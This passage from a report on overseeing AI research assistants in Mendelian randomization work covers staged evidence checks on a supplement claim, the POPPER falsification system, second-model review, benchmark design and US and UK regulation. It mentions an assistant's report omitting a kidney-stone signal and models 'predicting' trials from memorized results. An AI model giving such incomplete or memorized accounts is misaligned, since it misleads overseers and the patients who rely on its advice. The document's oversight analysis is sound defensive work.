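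The first MR estimate is an odds ratio of 0.90 per SD (0.83 to 0.98), which would support the claim. But a search for other traits shows that one variant also affects body weight, which affects fractures. Without that variant, the odds ratio is 0.95 (0.86 to 1.05). The plan required the result to pass this check, so the software removes the sentence "M prevents hip fractures". The claim is now only an association, and the remaining gates help decide whether M is worth testing in a trial.

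The search at the fourth gate finds one trial, in which 2,000 people took 400 mg a day for two years and another 2,000 took a placebo. Hip fractures occurred in 14 people on the tablets and 16 on placebo, a risk ratio of 0.88 (0.43 to 1.79), so the trial neither supports nor contradicts the claim. It also recorded 18 cases of kidney stones on the tablets and 9 on placebo. That difference could be due to chance, but the assistant's report hadn't mentioned it.

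At the fifth gate, the overseer learns that a 200 mg tablet raises the blood level by only half the difference between the high and low groups, so the predicted risk ratio is √0.85, or 0.92. If 20 in 1,000 people would otherwise break a hip within five years, the tablets would prevent 1.6 of those fractures. With the earlier allowance for disagreement between cohorts and trials, the range is from 6 fewer fractures to 5 more. The claim fails because the plan set 2 fewer per 1,000 as the smallest benefit worth having.

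The same analysis in another country's cohort, which used a different blood test, gives 0.93 (0.82 to 1.05). This is compatible with both the first result and no effect, so the claim fails the sixth gate too. A specialist in bone disease refuses the recommendation at the seventh gate and signs a shorter statement that people with higher levels of M had somewhat fewer hip fractures, that nobody knows whether the tablets prevent them, and that any larger trial should count kidney stones.

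Software could do all the arithmetic here, but people had to decide that body weight was a second path to fractures, that a trial of 400 mg was relevant to a dose of 200 mg, and that preventing 2 fractures per 1,000 was worth the trouble.

### Review by a second model, and POPPER

Having another model do the checking would be much cheaper. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this, called POPPER after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should try to refute their hypotheses. One agent proposes a test that should find nothing if the hypothesis is wrong. A model then judges whether the test is relevant, and another agent writes the code and returns a p-value.

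POPPER converts each p-value, p, into an e-value, a measure of evidence that can be multiplied across tests:

e = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is between 0 and 1.

In the published example κ is evidently 0.5, so e = 0.5 ÷ √p. POPPER accepts the hypothesis if the product of the e-values reaches 10, and a false hypothesis has at most a 10% chance of being accepted. Unlike ordinary p-values, e-values let the program stop as soon as it has enough evidence without raising that error rate, provided the tests are valid.

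The example hypothesis is that the gene *ZAP70* regulates interleukin-2, an immune signal. The first test found no evidence for this (p = 1, e = 0.5). The second found that *ZAP70* was more active in tissues where genes related to interleukin-2 were active (p = 0.0088, e = 5.3). The third didn't run, and the fourth linked rare variants in *ZAP70* to immune traits (p = 0.00047, e = 23). The published combined e-value is about 31, which is consistent with multiplying the four values if the test that didn't run counted as 0.5.

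The second test is confounded in a way that the arithmetic can't fix. Tissues with many immune cells would show more activity in all these genes even if *ZAP70* had no influence on interleukin-2. The relevance check did not detect this.

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on three sets of hypotheses. With a 10% target for false acceptances, it accepted 8% to 10% of the false hypotheses and 58% to 64% of the true ones. Without the relevance check, in which a model rates each proposed test, it accepted 34% and 30% of the false hypotheses in the two gene-related sets. This is good evidence that a model's check can help, even when the same kind of model proposed the test. The checker was somewhat lenient, rating 85% of proposed tests as strongly relevant, compared with 77% for human raters. The choice of model also mattered greatly. With Claude Haiku 3.5, a small and now old model, POPPER accepted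 78% of the false hypotheses in one set.

In a comparison with nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians, POPPER had similar error rates and worked 9.7 times as fast. With so few people, the comparison could have missed a considerable difference in error rates. Misread p-values accounted for 36% of POPPER's failures, and tests that didn't follow from the hypothesis for 17%. Invented facts accounted for under 1%, so a reviewer who looks mainly for those would miss most failures.

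The low rate of false acceptances is also little evidence that an assistant can detect confounding. Huang and colleagues created false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of their datasets. Shuffling a column of nutrient levels breaks its link with death, but also its link with smoking. No confounding remains after that, so an assistant that treated every association as a cause could easily pass this test.

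Review by a second model also catches fewer mistakes when the two models share errors. Suppose an assistant makes a serious mistake in 20 of 100 reports, and a second model misses 30% of the mistakes it reviews. If its misses are unrelated to the assistant's weak points, 6 bad reports get through. But if half the mistakes come from an error both models make, such as treating agreement between MR methods as proof that there is no pleiotropy, the reviewer misses all 10 of those and 3 of the rest, so 13 get through. Nobody seems to have measured this overlap for MR reports. A model from another company might share fewer errors, but it was probably trained on much of the same literature. It is safer to let a second model reject or question a report, but never to let its approval replace the rerun on other data or the expert.

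### Testing the assistant itself

An overseer can measure how often an assistant makes mistakes by giving it problems with known answers. The most flexible method is to simulate the outcome. The overseer takes real records of nutrients, age and smoking, then has a program generate deaths that depend on age and smoking but not on the nutrient. The nutrient is still associated with death, because smokers have lower levels of it. The overseer then removes the smoking data from some copies of the dataset and adds a true nutrient effect to others. A good assistant should find the true effects, adjust for smoking where it can, and say the question is open where it can't. The overseer should grade the assistant's advice as well as its estimate. Margolis and colleagues' simulated biobanks work in a broadly similar way.

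Simulations contain only the problems their designers thought of. Real data where the true effect is known to be zero, such as vitamin D's effect on age or sex, help fill that gap. *Reclaiming mendelian randomization from the deluge of papers and misleading findings* argues that this check would have cast serious doubt on the faulty non-linear method before anyone relied on it. The test set also needs some true effects, such as LDL cholesterol on heart disease, because otherwise an assistant that always answered "no effect" would score perfectly. Disguising the variable names also helps, because the assistant then has to use the data.

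A perfect score on a small test set is weak evidence of a low error rate. MR-MAS made no errors on ten pairs, but a system with a true error rate of 26% would do the same one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 5%, an assistant would need to make no errors on 59 pairs.

Trials offer the most realistic test because they measure the effects an overseer wants to predict. But past trials are a poor choice if the model may have been trained on their results. POPPER's guarantee depends on the agents' training being independent of the data they test, and testing them on a famous trial violates that condition. A model trained on text about beta-carotene can "predict" that the tablets raise smokers' risk of lung cancer without any ability to judge the evidence. Hiding the trial's name doesn't help much, because a description such as "29,133 male Finnish smokers" still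 identifies it. Trials published after the model's training ended are better, provided that the assistant can't search the web. Even then, the developer may have updated the model since, or the results may have been presented at a conference before publication. A sharp drop in accuracy from older to newer trials would suggest that the model had relied on memorized results.

Forecasts of trials that haven't reported avoid the problem. Before the results appear, the assistant records the probability that the trial will succeed and a range for the size of the effect. The overseer can score the probability by squaring its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better. If a trial fails, a forecast of 80% scores 0.64 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.04. The ziltivekimab trial that hasn't yet reported would be suitable. To show skill, an assistant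 has to score better over many trials than someone who gives every similar trial the same starting probability. That could take years, so until then an overseer will have to rely mostly on simulations and null pairs.

### What journals now require

Journals already use some of these checks. Williams and colleagues say that *PLOS Genetics* gives low priority to MR studies that search for new links unless the authors follow up those links with other evidence. Such studies must also correct for the number of tests and consider how plausible each link was beforehand. The journal encourages laboratory experiments but doesn't require them.

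*Reclaiming mendelian randomization* is stricter and advises rejecting papers that report only two-sample MR. One reason is that anyone can already look up results for the public datasets online, so these papers are "in effect, already published". Another is volume, since the journal *Lipids in Health and Disease* was receiving about 60 such papers a month. A blanket rule will sometimes reject a good study, but its authors can respond by adding another kind of evidence, which an overseer should want anyway. *Addressing the credibility crisis in Mendelian randomization* recommends checking first for a few key signs of validity, because a paper that lacks them may be meaningless even if it is technically flawless.

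The *Journal of Global Health* has a checklist called GRABDROP for papers that analyse large open datasets. Rudan, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories*, ask authors to declare five things:

- every paper of this type that each author has published in the past three years
- what makes the study original
- other studies of similar questions in the same dataset
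- how the authors dealt with multiple testing
- how far they used AI chatbots, and for which parts

The third item is especially useful for an overseer because it partly recovers the number of tests that separate teams have run on the same data. The journal has to rely on honest answers, whereas an overseer who holds the machine's log does not. Rudan and colleagues also warn editors against suspecting papers because they come from poorer countries, where open data give many researchers their first chance to do such work.

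According to DocCheck's *Demokratisierung der Wissenschaft oder Beibehaltung exzellenter Standards*, PLOS and Frontiers now automatically reject most papers based on open health datasets, though PLOS makes exceptions for authors who have done extra work to show that their results are robust. PLOS describes its policy more mildly, as common standards for the research question and the age of the dataset.

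### What UK Biobank and US regulators cover

UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* mainly protects data. Researchers may not feed participants' individual records into a publicly available generative model. If they train their own model on the records, they must return its learned parameters to UK Biobank, and they may not share a model that could reproduce individual data. They should also follow general good practice, including transparency and accountability. The policy has no specific rules on causal claims, multiple testing or who must approve an AI system's conclusions, so an assistant can comply fully and still recommend a supplement that doesn't work.

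The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more relevant framework, but it doesn't cover most of these assistants. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is an FDA draft that applies when AI produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Under the draft, a company would define the question and the model's role, assess the risk, plan and carry out tests of the model, record any departures from the plan, and decide whether the model is adequate. Higher-risk uses would need more checking. The draft excludes drug discovery, so it wouldn't apply to an assistant that suggests which protein to block, but it would apply if the same assistant analysed patient records to support the drug's approval. The FDA's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* also has broader principles, dated January 2026.

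The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main authority on supplement advertising in the United States. Its standard applies to the claim, whether a person or an assistant wrote it. The FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, which staff issued in 2022, says that health claims generally need randomized trials in people and that observational studies don't prove causation. It also says that adding "may" or "promising" doesn't make up for weak evidence. Observational evidence can be enough only if experts in the field accept it as a substitute and trials aren't feasible.

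The guidance doesn't have the force of law, and *FTC’s Clinical Trial Requirement Threatens Food Claim Rules*, by Keller and Heckman, a law firm with clients in the industry, disputes that the FTC can require trials for every health claim. But the underlying requirement for reliable evidence is enforceable. In April 2026 the FTC accused TruHeight, which sells supplements to make children taller, of relying on one flawed, company-sponsored study. *Concurring Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson and Meador, 2026) lists the alleged faults: the study was too small and short, lacked proper randomization, didn't account for sleep or diet, and tested only one of the products. The FTC has since finalized an order requiring TruHeight and its owners to pay $750,000 and barring them from making health claims without reliable evidence.

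These rules apply once a company advertises. *'Not prescription drugs'* (Stern, 2026) reports that the American College of Physicians wants supplements to need approval before sale, as drugs do, but that trade associations rejected the idea. For now, an overseer inside a company or research group may be the only person who checks a supplement claim before the public sees it.

### Delay, habit and lost benefits

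Every check stops some true claims. If each of seven checks lets through 90% of true claims, and their mistakes are independent, only 48% of true claims pass all seven (0.9⁷). POPPER alone missed about four in ten true hypotheses. An overseer should record each stopped claim and the reason it was stopped, and reopen a random sample every year. If many turn out to be true, some of the checks are too strict.

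Delay can also lead to deaths or illness. Suppose a supplement might prevent 2 heart attacks per 1,000 people over five years, and a million people could take it. If it works, each year of delay means 400 heart attacks that it could have prevented. If the chance that it works is only 10%, the expected number is 40 a year. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that it causes 5 equally serious illnesses per 1,000 over the same period, about the size of the harm from beta-carotene in ATBC. Releasing it would then cause an expected 50 illnesses a year, slightly more than the heart attacks it prevents. With a 20% chance of benefit, it would prevent an expected 80 heart attacks a year, more than the 50 illnesses it would cause. These inputs are invented, and small changes to them reverse the answer, which is a good reason to start the trial quickly.

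Expert time is the tightest constraint. At two hours per report, a thousand reports would take 2,000 hours, more than a year of one person's work. Reviewers under that pressure may start approving anything that looks professional. In *Artificial intelligence*, the editor of the journal *Sleep and Breathing* describes reviewing an MR paper for another journal and recommending only minor revisions, because it read well and the statistics seemed sound. Months later, what looked like the same paper arrived at *Sleep and Breathing* with the hypothesis reversed. This is one person's experience, but the reader was experienced and the paper looked plausible, as most assistants' reports will.

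The automatic gates should therefore come first, so that experts see fewer reports. Experts can also write down what they think the data support before they read the assistant's conclusion. The overseer can measure how carefully experts read by mixing in reports with planted errors. If a reviewer approves 6 of 20 faulty reports, the estimated miss rate is about 30%, though the true rate could be anywhere from 15% to 52%.

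### When weaker evidence is enough

Some decisions don't need the full sequence of checks. If an assistant suggests repeating a blood test, or eating more of an ordinary food that contains the nutrient, a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse. An overseer could reasonably accept such advice based on a replicated association and a plausible mechanism, as long as the report describes the evidence honestly. The registered question and the analysis log should stay in place even then, because they take little effort and show whether there was an association in the first place.

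The FTC allows a similar trade-off in its guidance. It weighs the value of a true claim and the cost of proving it against the consequences of a false one. In one example, a company says its supplement helps preserve vision into old age. Two large observational studies support the ingredient, there is a plausible mechanism, and a trial would be very costly and take at least ten years. If experts consider that kind of evidence adequate and nothing contradicts it, the company may make the claim, but it can't imply that users will see better immediately.

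Overseers should apply that example cautiously, because beta-carotene also once had supportive cohort studies and a plausible mechanism. "Safe" has to mean safe at the proposed dose and for the people who will take it. "Reversible" has to describe the possible harm as well as the treatment, since stopping a tablet doesn't reverse a lung cancer.
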